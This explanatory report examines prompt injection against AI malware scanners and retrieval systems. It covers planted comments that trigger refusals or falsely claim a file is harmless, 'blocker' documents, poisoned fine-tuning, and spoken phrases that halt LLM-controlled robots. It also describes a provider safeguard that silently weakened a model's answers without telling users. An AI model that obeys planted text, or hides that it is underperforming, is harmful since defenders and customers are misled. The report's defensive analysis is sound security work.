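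A related experiment shows how much such counts can vary. In *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get* (2026), researchers gave models different descriptions of the user. In 16,117 answers from the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B, a scanning program found 48 security issues for the neutral description and between 34 and 71 for the others. The highest count was 48% above the neutral one, a larger gap than CrowdStrike's, but the researchers found no systematic pattern. They did not test DeepSeek-R1 or use politically sensitive groups, so CrowdStrike could still be right about that model.

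Darin LaHood, a Republican congressman who sponsored a bill to ban DeepSeek from US government devices, nevertheless used the finding to make a political argument. Uren quotes him as citing the research to show that the Chinese Communist Party will use any tool to undermine American security. CrowdStrike's own view that the flaws were probably unintended gives that claim little support.

### Fable 5's hidden safeguard

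Anthropic's restriction on frontier AI development is better documented, because Anthropic described it in the system card when it released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Willison (2026) quotes the passage, which covers requests such as designing AI chips or building the infrastructure to train large models. Fable 5 would still answer these requests itself, but less effectively and without the notice users get when its cyber and biology classifiers act.

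Anthropic said it could change the user's prompt before the model read it, use steering vectors (sets of numbers that push the model's internal calculations in a chosen direction), or use parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which alters a model's behaviour by training a small number of parameters. It estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. If those organisations sent an average amount of traffic, the safeguard would affect roughly 30% of their requests. They probably send much more than average, which would lower the share.

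Anthropic gave two reasons for the restriction besides its commercial terms. In the revised version of its *System Card* (2026), Anthropic worries about speeding up other developers who might build equally dangerous systems without equally good safeguards, though it is unsure how severe this risk is. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* that the company also cited national security, because it does not want foreign adversaries to use Claude to improve their chips.

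Anthropic had a different reason for hiding the restriction. A visible safeguard takes time to build because it has to hold up when people probe its limits. A hidden one can be narrower, which let Anthropic release the model quickly with few false positives, according to the company's statement that Willison reposted. Hiding the restriction has the real advantage that attackers cannot easily learn its limits, but it is objectionable because honest customers cannot easily learn them either.

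*It blocked us at 'hello!' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* (Claburn, 2026) compared unannounced changes to a prompt with a man-in-the-middle attack, in which someone secretly alters messages between two parties. A customer whose prompt was changed would have been wrong about what the model had read, although the comparison isn't exact because the customer had chosen to send the message to Anthropic. An outside researcher measuring Fable 5's skill at AI development could also have mistaken the restriction for a lack of ability.

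The critics were reacting to Anthropic's description of the safeguard. They could hardly have pointed to a weakened answer, since nothing would have marked it as one. The description does not show that the safeguard made any code insecure, although Anthropic does report that early prototypes caused repeated reasoning failures in the model. The launched version did not increase the model's "apparent distress", which Anthropic was tracking, but that measure does not test the quality of the model's code.

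On 10 June, Anthropic called the concealment the "wrong tradeoff" and dropped it, so flagged requests now go visibly to Opus 4.8. The review *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, on the forum LessWrong, defends the restriction as legitimate even if competition was part of the motive, but calls the original concealment a serious mistake. This seems right. A visible switch still denies customers the best model, but they can check the weaker answer more carefully or go elsewhere. By Anthropic's reasoning, the visible version is probably broader, so more people may run into it, adding to the many wrong refusals that Fable 5's other classifiers were already causing.

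### Who controls the list

Some critics argue that whoever decides which subjects a model restricts gains power over its users. The evidence largely supports this for power over the information users receive. Liu and colleagues found that Chinese-developed models treat China as a special case, and Uren points to Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, which wrote that Musk was fitter than the basketball player LeBron James. These examples show control over what a model writes, but they don't measure how far users believe it.

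Anthropic's safeguard shows that a provider can also limit its customers' work without telling them. Anthropic competes with some of its customers, and for two days it could secretly make its product less useful to them. Nobody has shown that it used the safeguard to damage a competitor, but customers had only Anthropic's own account of where the limits were.

The claim that such control helps someone break into computers is mostly inference. If CrowdStrike's rates are correct, 272 of 1,000 programs that DeepSeek-R1 wrote for Tibetan control systems would have severe flaws, instead of 190. A hostile state that wanted to attack those systems would gain 82 more targets, but it would still have to learn who had used the model and find the flaw in each program. There is no public evidence that anyone has done this.

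An outsider who can predict the list might benefit too. Attackers already plant forbidden text to make models refuse. A subject that lowered the quality of code would be more useful to them, because no error or refusal would warn the victim. However, CrowdStrike put the sensitive subjects in the system prompt, which outsiders normally cannot edit. It did not test whether the same words would have any effect in a file or on a web page.

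Disclosure reduces these risks without helping attackers much. The notices with Anthropic's refusals, for example, name the category without revealing how the classifier works. An open-weight model with restrictions trained into it has no separate component to send such a notice. Defenders who switch to such a model to avoid refusals, as Hugging Face did with a Chinese model, therefore need to test it on their own kind of work, including the names and places that appear in it.

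## The case that the fault lies in the systems built around the model

Several security companies think the fault lies in the software that calls the model, which defenders who depend on restricted models can change to protect themselves. In their view, text planted in malware to trigger a refusal is dangerous only if the scanner lets that refusal decide whether the file passes. Socket's *Mini Shai-Hulud, Miasma, and Hades Worms Target Bioinformatics and MCP Developers* describes the comment in the Hades packages as a trick against "naive LLM-first triage systems", meaning scanners that ask a language model first and rely on its answer. ESET argues that no single language model should have sole authority over a verdict. Zscaler advises that a scanner that refuses to analyse a file should "escalate it and never clear it".

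Fetterman (2026) of Cisco Talos makes a similar argument in *Ignore all instructions and read this blog*. He writes that attackers are right to assume AI tools will examine their files. He would keep the tools but design them to always treat text inside a sample as evidence and never as an instruction. These companies all sell security products, so they benefit from advice to add more layers, but the reasoning is easy to check by following one file through two scanners.

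### One file, two scanners

Suppose an attacker uploads a JavaScript package. Its main file opens with a request for help with a weapon, written as a comment, and then has a long scrambled string that the program decodes and runs.

A simple scanner sends a single prompt containing a fixed instruction, such as a request to list any problems, followed by the text of the file. The provider's classifier detects the weapons request and stops the answer. The scanner receives a response with no error code, finds no problems listed and approves the package. Olejnik warns in *Hard-stopping AI agent pipelines with prompt-level kill switches* that such a stop can look like a normal completion unless the software treats it as an error.

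A layered scanner runs conventional checks before it calls the model. JFrog lists three signs that gave away a similar package without any AI: it ran a script before installation although it supposedly contained only type definitions, it decoded and ran a disguised string, and it required Bun for no good reason. The scanner records signs like these, then gives the model the file in a marked block and states that everything in the block is material to examine. The classifier stops the answer again, but this time the scanner reads the label on the response, records the file as unassessed and suspicious, and holds it back while a second model, a sandbox or a person examines it.

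The planted text caused a refusal in both cases. The layered scanner did not make the refusal less likely, but it did not count the refusal as a pass, and the attack can succeed only if a refusal counts as a pass.

Some real scanners combine features of both. Panther's *Nothing to Declare* describes one that monitors npm. The scanner selects new packages by their install scripts and other warning signs, applies 11 sets of search rules, and analyses the code and any compiled files. It then puts all the results into a prompt for a language model, which judges the package. A refusal at this last step could waste the earlier work unless the scanner can act on its findings without the model.

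### Keeping data apart from instructions

Marking the file as data takes a few lines of code. It helps against a planted instruction to report the file as clean, but probably less against text planted to trigger a refusal. JFrog explains that the safety filter checks the whole input, so it reacts to forbidden text anywhere in the file. In JFrog's trial, Claude's filter blocked the file no matter how the researchers supplied it.

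Removing comments before the model reads the code is more promising, because neither the model nor the classifier then receives the text planted in them. *Adversarial deception* (2026), a study by Cloudflare, which runs customers' scripts on its network, calls this "trivial but highly effective". The program usually runs the same without its comments.

Attackers can get around comment removal by putting their text elsewhere in the code. In late 2025, Koi Security caught an npm package that stored its message to AI scanners in an unused variable. Clive Robinson pointed out under Schneier's post that a model processes even variable names as text, though the computer treats them only as labels. Cloudflare suggests replacing them with neutral names such as "variable1", but an honest programmer's names help a model understand the code. The scanner should also keep the original file, since a deleted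 comment may be good evidence that the file is malicious.

### Reading the reason for a stop

A scanner can only escalate a refusal that its software detects. With the Claude 4 models, a program that checked only for Anthropic's refusal label could have treated a written refusal as an analysis. Input that failed a validation check produced an error code instead of the label. Anthropic now also labels refusals that the model was trained to give, but a scanner that uses several companies' models still has to handle several forms of refusal.

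A simpler approach is to define what counts as a verdict and treat any other output as no verdict. If the program accepts only "malicious" or "clean" in a fixed field, a refusal, a timeout or a partial answer leaves the file unassessed. This rule also covers failures that nobody anticipated. When Cloudflare's researchers added 1,000 or more planted comments to a script, some of the most advanced models returned garbled text or refusals instead of an answer in the required format.

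The right next step still depends on why the scan stopped. After a timeout, the scanner can try again. A refusal about weapons is very odd for a JavaScript package and justifies a closer look. A refusal on cybersecurity grounds is harder to interpret, because real malware and legitimate security tools can both cause it. Anthropic's newer responses name the classifier that caused the refusal, so a scanner can tell the two kinds of refusal apart.

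JFrog also watched some blocked answers as they appeared. The model had already identified the disguised code and the planted prompt when the filter replaced its analysis with a refusal. Anthropic tells programmers to discard partial answers, which is sensible in a chatbot, but a scanner that does so may discard a correct warning. The provider's filter interrupted the detection, so it is hard to blame the scanner's builder alone.

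### Failing closed

A scanner that fails closed holds back every file without a verdict, and someone eventually has to clear them. Help Net Security's *A single malware file can outweigh an entire AI dataset* (2026) reports that a trained analyst may need hours to weeks to confirm a malware verdict. In one demonstration, AI agents spent 46 minutes on a single modest-sized sample with no serious defences.

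An attacker can exploit this by uploading, say, 100 harmless packages with planted text. If an analyst needs two hours to clear each one, the attacker's few minutes of effort use up 200 hours of work, or five weeks for one person. ESET expects attackers to try something similar by steering AI agents towards actions that require human review.

Automated checks can examine held files first, so that people review only the unclear ones. A scanner can also hold only the affected file. Olejnik recommends keeping each item's state separate so that one refusal cannot suppress a whole batch. If attackers can plant text only in their own packages, they mainly delay those packages. The problem is worse when outsiders can add text to other people's material, for instance in a bug report that the scanner reads together with the code.

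Zscaler also recommends a cooldown period, during which nobody in an organisation can install a newly released package. This gives analysts time to examine the package before anyone there installs it, whether or not a model has refused. But it delays new versions that fix security flaws, so the organisation needs a way to make exceptions.

### Several engines and older methods

If refusals are rare, sending each refused file to a second model costs little. But the backup won't help if the same filter blocks it. In JFrog's trial, Gemini's chatbot identified the malware, but a filter blocked the response when the researchers used the programming interface. A Qwen model running on JFrog's own computers read the whole file. An open-weight model is therefore a natural backup, for the same reason Hugging Face used one.

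An attacker can also prepare for the backup. The Hades comment contained fake instructions along with the weapons text, so a model that ignores the weapons request might still follow an instruction to report the file as clean. A file that triggered a refusal should therefore remain suspect even if the backup reports it as clean.

Using two models on every file also causes more false alarms. Suppose each model wrongly flags 5% of harmless files and misses 20% of malware, and the scanner holds a file if either model flags it. If their mistakes are independent, the scanner will hold 9.75% of harmless files (1 − 0.95²) and miss only 4% of malware. Real models probably share more mistakes than independent ones would. Cloudflare found that detection was close to 100% for scripts under 500 kilobytes but only 12 to 18% for those over 3 megabytes, with or without planted comments. A second model would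 probably miss many of the same large files.

The choice of model and reasoning setting also matters. *Sorry, I can't help with that* (Bianco, 2026) describes a Cisco Talos evaluation of 66 combinations of the two for security work. Higher reasoning settings sometimes produced weaker or blocked responses, so the most expensive option isn't always the safest. Bianco advises teams to test models repeatedly on cases from their own work.

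Conventional methods don't have these weaknesses, and ESET's Juraj Janosik told Help Net Security that some may be cheaper and more reliable than complex AI models. But they can also miss malware. Many scanners use YARA, a tool that searches files for patterns typical of known malware. *Vibe Coded Malware* reports that AI coding tools can produce many versions of the same malicious script that YARA rules don't recognise, but that monitoring what the script does still works well.

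Socket found a package that contained no stealer. The package searched the victim's computer for a separate malicious file and tried to run it, so a scanner that looked for both parts together could have missed it. Socket's own AI scanner detected what the package was doing, but this does not show that the scanner can withstand planted text, because in this campaign the planted comment was in the file the package lacked.

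### Clearing the conversation

A refused passage left in a conversation's history can keep causing refusals. A file scanner can avoid this by starting a new conversation for each file, but the model then cannot connect one file with another, which would make a case like Socket's split package harder to understand.

An assistant that needs a long history has to find the passage that caused the refusal. The operator of the Wikipedia agent could replace Anthropic's test string automatically because it was always the same, but a request about weapons can be worded in any way. The software can instead delete the last document it added before the refusal, but this also removes anything useful in that document. If an agent regularly fetches the same page, it must also skip that page next time, or it will load the same text again.

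### Planted text as a sign of malice

Fetterman argues that text meant for a model must always be plaintext, so it can always be detected. His earliest example is FRUITSHELL, a short script that gives an attacker remote control of a computer. It opens with a comment that describes it to AI tools as a harmless prime number generator. Over the next 15 months, Cisco Talos found the same comment, word for word, in nine other scripts from at least four actors, so a single search could have found them all. Talos now looks for such text with a tool called CAIRN. According to Help Net Security's *Researchers uncover malware that uses AI to choose its next move* (2026), CAIRN uses only metadata, without downloading or running the malware.

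Koi Security's detection of the npm package shows that this can work, since the planted message triggered its scanner. But the package had been on npm since February 2024, and it had 18,988 downloads and was still available when The Hacker News (2025) reported on it that December. Readable text helps defenders only if someone looks for it and the registry then removes the package.

Language models notice planted text much more reliably when there is a lot of it. In Cloudflare's study, models detected an average of 67.3% of malicious scripts without planted comments. Detection rose to 99% when planted comments made up more than a quarter of the file, but fell to 53.3% when they made up less than 1%. These comments claimed that the code was safe rather than asking about weapons, so the percentages may not apply to refusal triggers. Still, an attacker has good reason to keep the text short,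 as UAC-0099 did in GuardBreaker.

An attacker can escape a word search by rewording or translating the line, but a scanner that records refusals can detect any wording that makes the classifier stop the answer. Wording that the classifier ignores doesn't help an attacker who needs a refusal. This method doesn't work against text that persuades a model to call the file clean, because that text doesn't cause a refusal.

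Neither the planted text nor the refusal proves that a file is malicious. A package for testing AI safety filters, for example, may contain many forbidden requests. Suppose 100 malicious packages and 300 harmless ones in a library contain such text. A package with the text then has a one in four chance of being malicious, which is enough to justify inspecting it but not deleting it automatically.

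### Objections to the repairs

ESET concedes that current models do not reliably separate data from instructions. A scanner can tolerate this weakness when the result is a refusal, because its software can detect that no verdict arrived. But nothing warns the software when planted text produces a false clean verdict in the right format. Fetterman reports that the most effective attack techniques steered the outcome in the attacker's favour in about 35% of test runs, so the conventional checks must be able to catch malicious files that the model has approved.

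Limiting each hold to one file and checking held files automatically only partly addresses the objection about flooding. An attacker who can produce enough unclear cases will still keep the reviewers busy. A small team may then be tempted to let unassessed files through, which would restore the original weakness.

Most of the repairs don't help a programmer who pastes a package into a chatbot. Tom's Hardware thought that purpose-built scanners were probably better configured, but the programmer has no second engine or queue for suspicious files and has to decide what the refusal means. An employer can help by following Zscaler's advice to let company computers install packages only from a private library that filters them first. The chatbot is then no longer the last check, but someone working alone may not have such a library.

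Bianco objects that during an investigation the attacker is already inside the network, so there may be no file to hold back. He accepts that an AI agent's refusals should go to a person, but notes that the delay may let the attacker finish. He wants security teams to set the limits in their own software and to be able to lift specific ones temporarily, with authorisation. A team that rents a model usually cannot set or lift the provider's filters.

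## How often refusal-triggering attacks succeed in tests

In controlled tests, attackers who planted text to make a model refuse blocked anywhere from none to almost all of the legitimate requests they targeted. The rate depended mostly on how much the attacker knew about the target and on what the researchers counted as a refusal. A bare request for weapons instructions, like the ones in Hades and GuardBreaker, rarely made the newest models refuse, but text written to fit the user's question often did.

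### Refusal triggers and false claims

Some malware authors plant text meant to trigger a refusal, which works if the subject makes the model refuse or a classifier block the request. Some plant false claims that the file is harmless, which work if the model treats them as true. The Hades comment apparently included both. *ALIBI* (2026) covers only false claims, specifically signs of legitimacy planted in compiled programs.

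A cautious model is probably easier to stop with forbidden text but harder to fool with a false claim. So if false claims often succeed, that wouldn't show that refusals help attackers, and it might be a reason to make models more suspicious.

Planted instructions to stop work are harder to classify, because a model that follows one appears to refuse even though its restrictions may have played no part. The same is true when planted text leads a model to answer that it doesn't know. Several studies count these outcomes together with safety refusals, so their success rates don't measure safety refusals alone.

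### Attacks on the safeguard itself

Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2025) report the highest success rates in *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword*, but they also gave the attacker the most access. They assumed the attacker could insert a short text into the template that a user's software adds to every request, for example by breaking into the user's computer or offering a doctored template for download. When the user then asks an innocent question, the safeguard checks it together with the planted text. In the easiest version of the attack, the attacker also has the safeguard's parameters and can use them to search for text that the safeguard will reject.

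The main targets were three generations of Llama Guard, Meta's family of open-weight classifiers. The researchers also attacked Vicuna, an older open-weight chat model, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. They measured how many safe requests each system rejected. These requests were general questions, programming tasks, maths problems, logic puzzles and reading exercises.

| What the attacker had | Target | Position of the text | Safe requests blocked |
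|---|---|---|---|
| The safeguard's parameters | Llama Guard 3 | End | 98.8% |
| The safeguard's parameters | Llama Guard 3 | Random | 83.5% |
| Only its answers | Llama Guard 3 | End | 85.1% |
| Only its answers | Llama Guard 3 | Random | 51.3% |
| Only its answers | GPT-3.5 | End | 52.7% |
| Only its answers | GPT-4o | End | 15.5% |
| Text made for Llama Guard 3 | GPT-4o | End | 0.7% |

The planted text in the first row averaged only 40 characters. Banning openly toxic words from it barely helped, and the attack still blocked 97.6% of safe requests. Newer versions of Llama Guard were easier to trigger. With the text in a random position, the attack succeeded 53.5% of the time against the original, 79.6% against the second version and 83.5% against the third.

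These results show a risk for a company that protects its service with an open-weight classifier, because attackers can download the same classifier and test attacks on it. They are weaker evidence that scanners are at risk, because the attack worked best on short requests and a source file is usually much longer than a general question. The attack also required control of the user's template, and an attacker with that control can do a lot of other damage.

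Zhang and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o resisted the attacks because it reasons before answering, which makes it less sensitive to meaningless text. This explanation is doubtful, since GPT-4o is not usually counted among reasoning models. It may have resisted because it was a stronger model than the others.

The researchers also tried corrupting OpenAI's models through further training. GPT-3.5 refused 57.4% of safe requests after training on 10 poisoned examples, and 77.8% in a version of the attack that used 20 examples and a trigger phrase. The rates for GPT-4o were 2.3% and 12.5%. This attack requires access to the model's training, so these results are weak evidence about attacks that plant text in files.

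Two defences reduced the success of the main attack but made the safeguards much less accurate. One randomly altered parts of each request, and the other added protective text to it. With these defences, the safeguards caught fewer than 30% of the unsafe prompts and wrongly flagged more than 10% of the safe ones.

### Documents that block an answer

Many assistants use retrieval-augmented generation, which searches a collection of documents and gives the model the best matches before it answers a question. If outsiders can add to the collection, as with reviews or wiki pages, an attacker can plant a document that keeps the model from answering.

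Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov (2024), in *Machine Against the RAG*, used one "blocker" document per question to stop a system from answering. The attacker didn't know which model the system used but knew the question's exact wording, and could keep editing the document and querying the system until the attack worked. The researchers tested six open-weight models on 100 questions from a collection of Wikipedia articles and 100 from a collection of web pages. They counted a question as blocked if the system answered it before the attack but not afterwards.

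Documents tuned by trial and error blocked between 28% and 73% of the questions, depending on the model and the collection. Perhaps only a few of the blocked questions drew safety refusals. The researchers tuned some documents to trigger a safety refusal and others to make the model say it lacked information or could not give misleading answers, but they counted any non-answer as a success. They also stopped tuning a document as soon as the system replied "I don't know", which it was instructed to say when it could not answer.

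They also planted direct instructions, which allow a clearer comparison. In one setting, an instruction to claim a lack of information blocked 82% of questions put to a Mistral model, while an instruction to refuse on safety grounds blocked only 21%. The smaller Vicuna model followed both about equally often. The effect of a planted excuse evidently varies by model, and the safety excuse was not always the most effective.

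Documents tuned for one of the six models mostly failed on the others, blocking between 0% and 19% of questions. The researchers also tuned documents directly against three commercial models. These documents blocked 30% of questions on GPT-4o mini, 10% on GPT-4o and 30% on Gemini 1.5 Flash. This test used only ten questions, so a single success changes the rate by ten percentage points.

Shafran and colleagues also found that models with higher scores on a standard safety benchmark were easier to block. This fits the critics' argument that attackers can exploit caution, but six models are too few to establish it.

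The weak transfer between models limited the threat, because an attacker had to experiment on the target system and risk detection. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Becomes a Vulnerability*, largely removed this limitation. Their attacker builds an imitation of the target system around a different model and has a language model write a document for one expected question. Once the document makes the imitation refuse to answer, the attacker plants it in the target's document collection. The document works without instructions by presenting the subject of the question as dangerous or legally restricted, so that answering seems to break the rules that most developers train into their models.

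The researchers tested nine models with 200 questions from each of three collections. The attack stopped the models from answering between 46% and 94.5% of the questions they could otherwise answer. On OpenAI's GPT-5.2, the rates for the three collections were 76.3%, 68.5% and 94.5%. Documents written to attack Llama-3-8B, a small model from 2024, blocked answers to 83.3% of the questions in one collection when used on GPT-5.2. This result strongly supports the critics' claim that an outsider can predict what will stop a model, because developers restrict similar subjects.

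Writing a document for the attack also took only about nine calls to a language model, compared with 3,913 for the trial-and-error method of Shafran and colleagues.

The 94.5% rate for GPT-5.2 rests on a small sample, since the published percentages imply that the model answered only about 65 of that collection's 200 questions even before the attack. Li and colleagues also count replies stating an inability to answer as refusals. A model may give such a reply because it has accepted a forged court order as genuine, much as it might accept a false claim that a file is harmless.

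### Plain weapons text

Li and colleagues also repeated an older attack that plants an explicit demand for dangerous instructions, unrelated to the user's question. This attack is much closer to the comments in Hades and GuardBreaker. It blocked 68% to 75% of questions on Llama-3-8B, 2.0% to 5.6% on GPT-5.2, and 3.7% to 22.5% on the other seven models.

The published percentages for GPT-5.2 correspond to about 12 blocked questions out of 326. The system passed the planted text to the model for about 292 of the 326, so GPT-5.2 failed to answer roughly 4% of the time when it received the text. Some of these failures may have occurred simply because the planted document replaced one that contained the answer.

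Forbidden text therefore affects the newest of these models much less than its subject would suggest, at least when it is unrelated to the user's question. The result may not apply to a product with a strict classifier, such as the filter that stopped Claude in JFrog's trial, because a subject may trigger the classifier even if it would not affect the model itself.

The defences that Li and colleagues tested also worked better against crude attacks. One was Prompt-Guard, a small classifier from Meta that screened new documents for planted instructions before they entered the collection. In one collection, it cut the share of questions blocked on GPT-5.2 from 87.7% to zero for an attack that ordered the model to refuse for safety reasons. The newer attack, which contains no instructions, still blocked an average of 62.1% of questions across all models and collections.

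Other defences did little against the newer attack or helped only with some collections. Rewording the user's question lowered the attack's success rate on GPT-5.2 from 68.5% to 43.8% in one collection but had almost no effect in the other two. A fake-news detector lowered the success rate from 76.3% to 53.7% in one collection and from 94.5% to 76.9% in another, but hardly changed it in the third. A second check on whether each refusal was justified also failed, because the planted document gave a plausible reason for refusing.

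Each document in this attack blocks only one question and its close variants, so an attacker has to guess what users will ask. This protects a general assistant to some extent, but it would protect a malware scanner much less, because a scanner's prompt is nearly the same for every file. However, Li and colleagues tested general-knowledge questions, and a model may treat an alarming document differently from an alarming comment in a program.

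### Robots that stop

A robot controlled by a language model can also stop for the wrong reason. In *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-controlled robots*, Steinberg and Gal (2026) simulated a household robot whose model receives a picture of the room, its current task and a transcript of what the microphone picks up. The attacker can only add a few words to the transcript that sound like an ordinary safety warning or an order to stop, for instance by playing a recording near the robot.

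The simulation tested four models: Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 Nano, InternVL3.5 and Qwen3-VL. Without a planted phrase, they wrongly stopped in fewer than 0.5% of trials. The five most effective of 15 phrases made them stop in 67.6% of trials on average, with rates for individual models between 45% and 84%. Most of the other phrases were much less effective, particularly those describing a danger that should have been visible to the camera.

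Playing two different warnings had more effect than repeating one. GPT-5 Nano stopped in 96.7% of trials after two different warnings and in 69.4% after a repeated warning. Steinberg and Gal think the models treat different warnings as independent evidence of an emergency. Doing so is normally good safety engineering, but the model can't detect that both warnings came from the same loudspeaker.

They tested six defensive prompts against an undefended baseline. Telling the models to distrust everything they heard lowered the average stop rate to 11.7%, but all four models then responded to fewer than 7% of genuine hazards. Qwen3-VL rarely stopped under this instruction, but in 88% of trials it spent its turn acknowledging the warning instead of continuing the task. It often stalled this way without an attack, too. Subtracting the rate at which it did so leaves 31.5 percentage points of disruption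 attributable to the attack, although the paper gives inconsistent figures for that rate.

Steinberg and Gal also tested a version of Qwen3-VL with its safety training removed by altering its parameters. Across all phrases and defences, it stopped in 14.5% of trials, compared with 13.8% for the original, so the experiment does not show that trained refusals caused the stops. They conclude that the weakness comes from the model's general tendency to follow instructions, which safety training reinforces but does not create. They tested only one altered model, and the alteration may have left some cautious behaviour in place. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that training models to refuse less could prevent such attacks.

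A robot that stops when somebody shouts a warning is also doing what its owner wants. Its mistake is misidentifying the speaker, so the paper recommends checking the source of a warning outside the language model.

### Refusal triggers in code

Few published tests put refusal triggers into code, and those that do are small. *Acoda* (2026), a paper on protecting code from analysis by language models, tested ten programs, each with an added fragment that never runs and has comments labelling it as dangerous. The researchers asked two small models, DS-Coder-6.7B and CodeLlama-7B, to analyse each program three times. Each model refused in some of its 30 answers, but in fewer than half. The fragment also told the model not to analyse the code, so some refusals may have been responses to that instruction rather than to the apparent danger.

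*Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation* (2026) tested a much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers planted misleading comments, legal threats or text about weapons of mass destruction in disguised code, then asked Claude to make the code readable. The planted text had no effect, and in all seven tests Claude identified it as a prompt injection or as code that never runs.

Claude Opus 4.6 and the smaller Haiku 4.5 both refused in all three runs when the researchers added readable functions that worked like real malware. In this test, such code triggered refusals better than any text about weapons. But when the researchers disguised the same kind of code, Opus 4.6 treated the job as an investigation and explained the malware completely.

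This would be a problem for defenders, because scanners are meant to read malware. It also matches Hugging Face's experience with real attack commands. An attacker may therefore get a refusal without planting anything to trigger it, although conventional tools can easily detect readable malicious functions.

Seven tests is a small sample. If planted text caused refusals 35% of the time, seven tests would still produce no refusals about once in 20 attempts. The result for Opus 4.6 may also no longer describe what customers get, because Anthropic's newer models have stricter classifiers, and the one informal trial of the Hades file on Fable 5 ended in a paused chat.

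### What Talos and Cloudflare measured

Cisco Talos and Cloudflare have published larger bodies of evidence on malicious code, but most of it concerns false claims rather than refusal triggers. Fetterman describes 84 samples that Talos collected from four malware families between January 2025 and July 2026. All contain plain-language text meant to influence automated analysis.

Talos gives a 35% success rate for the best techniques, counting every outcome that helped the attacker. Its summary does not separate refusals from false clean verdicts, or state how many models and runs produced the 35%. The FRUITSHELL comment falsely says that the file is harmless and that AI tools need not analyse it, but it contains no forbidden subject for a model to refuse. The 35% is therefore a poor estimate of how often weapons text would stop a scanner. Since it covers only the best techniques, the average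 rate was presumably lower.

Cloudflare (2026) tested only false claims that code was safe. In March 2026 its researchers had noticed a script with thousands of lines of such claims, written in several languages and addressed to AI reviewers. For the test, they took 100 scripts already known to be malicious or abusive, about half of them for phishing, and made 23 versions of each with between one and 1,000 comments claiming the code was safe. They ran these through four cheaper models and three of the most advanced. Running every version once on every model would take 16,100 calls, and Cloudflare made 18,400, so it presumably ran some versions more than once.

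The cheaper models differed widely. Twenty comments reduced one model's detection rate from 90% to 67%, while another flagged 91% of the scripts when they contained 1,000 comments.

Cloudflare found that detection dropped when comments made up less than 1% of a file, but file size may explain part of the drop. Comments are more likely to fall below 1% of a script when the script is long, and the models did very badly on long scripts even without comments.

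The study shows almost nothing about refusals because Cloudflare counted them together with answers in the wrong format. A high count could mean that models refused because of the text or that a thousand comments led them to format their answers incorrectly. Cloudflare could have tested refusal triggers just by adding one more set of comments, about forbidden subjects instead of safety, to the same 100 scripts.

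### The studies compared

| Study | What the attacker could do | Systems tested | What counted as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Insert text into a user's requests, sometimes with the safeguard's parameters | Llama Guard 1 to 3, Vicuna, GPT-3.5, GPT-4o | A safeguard rejects a safe request | 98.8% on Llama Guard 3, at most 15.5% on GPT-4o |
| Shafran and colleagues | Add one document and tune it on the target | Six open-weight models, with small tests on commercial ones | Any non-answer | 28% to 73%, but 0% to 19% when reused on another open-weight model |
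| Li and colleagues, fitted text | Add one document, with no access to the target | Nine models, including GPT-5.2 | Any refusal or statement of being unable to answer | 46% to 94.5% |
| Li and colleagues, plain weapons text | Add one document, with no access to the target | The same nine models | The same | 68% to 75% on Llama-3-8B, 2% to 6% on GPT-5.2 |
| Steinberg and Gal | Add a few spoken words | Four models in a simulated robot | The robot stops | 67.6% on average for the five best phrases |
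| *Acoda* | Add a fragment to a program | Two small coding models | The model refuses to analyse the program | Under 50% |
| *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation* | Add comments or text to code | Claude Opus 4.6 | The text changes the model's behaviour | 0 of 7 |
| Fetterman | Put messages for AI tools in malware | Not named in Talos' summary | Any outcome that favours the attacker | About 35% for the best techniques |
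| Cloudflare | Add false claims of safety to malicious scripts | Seven unnamed models | The model fails to flag the script | Detection fell from 90% to 67% on the most vulnerable model |

Averaging these results would be a mistake because they cover different attackers and victims. The 98.8% rate is for a classifier whose parameters the attacker has, and the 4% rate is for GPT-5.2 answering general questions. The closest evidence for malware with a plain comment about weapons is the older attack that Li and colleagues repeated and the seven tests on Claude Opus 4.6. Both suggest that such malware rarely triggers trained refusals in strong models.

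### From the laboratory to working systems

Attacks may succeed more often in tests than in the field because researchers usually give the attacker advantages that a malware author lacks. An attacker who tunes a document on the target itself, or knows the exact question it will be asked, is much more likely to succeed than one who pastes the same comment into every file. Real malware authors often seem to copy text without testing it. Help Net Security reports that Talos traced one message for suppressing AI analysis to a named red-team instructor, and that the message appeared in unrelated malware within 12 months of its first confirmed use by attackers. The experiments also leave out the conventional checks that can catch a file after a model refuses to analyze it.

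Researchers also tend to publish the best techniques. The headline success rates reported by Talos and by Steinberg and Gal both come from the most effective texts, and an attacker would have to know which ones those are.

Collections of malware can also exaggerate the threat, because many samples never reach a victim. Kovacs (2026), in *AI Speeds Up Malware Development, Not Its Success Rate*, reports that the security company Palo Alto Networks examined 405 malware samples linked to AI and found only 12 (3%) on computers in everyday use. If the same proportion held for Talos' 84 samples, two or three would have reached a real target. This estimate is rough, because the 405 samples included many uses of AI other than evading a scanner.

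The laboratory rates could just as plausibly be too low, because most tests on strong models do not measure how many more answers a commercial product's separate classifier would stop. If a model refuses 4% of files that contain weapons text, and a classifier independently stops half of all such files, the product fails to analyse 52% of them. Nobody has published the share that classifiers stop in current products, but it could easily be larger than the share the models refuse.

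Researchers finalize their test texts before they publish, but an attacker with a subscription to the same scanner can also change and retest a comment every day until it works. Attackers often need only one success. If each of the 19 packages that Socket first found in the Hades campaign had an independent 4% chance of causing a refusal, the chance of at least one refusal would be 54%. In practice, packages with the same comment would tend to succeed or fail together, but an attacker can vary the comment.

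The effect of a single refusal can also last longer in deployment than in tests. Most experiments start a new conversation after each question, whereas an agent that keeps its history may go on refusing, as the Wikipedia agent did for twelve hours. Counting this as one blocked request out of a hundred would greatly understate the harm.

There appear to be no published figures for how often the actual Hades and GuardBreaker comments stop current commercial models with all their classifiers running, or for how many scanners in use let a file through when the model refuses. Without both numbers, nobody can estimate how many malicious files have escaped detection this way, and a missed file leaves little evidence of why the scanner missed it.

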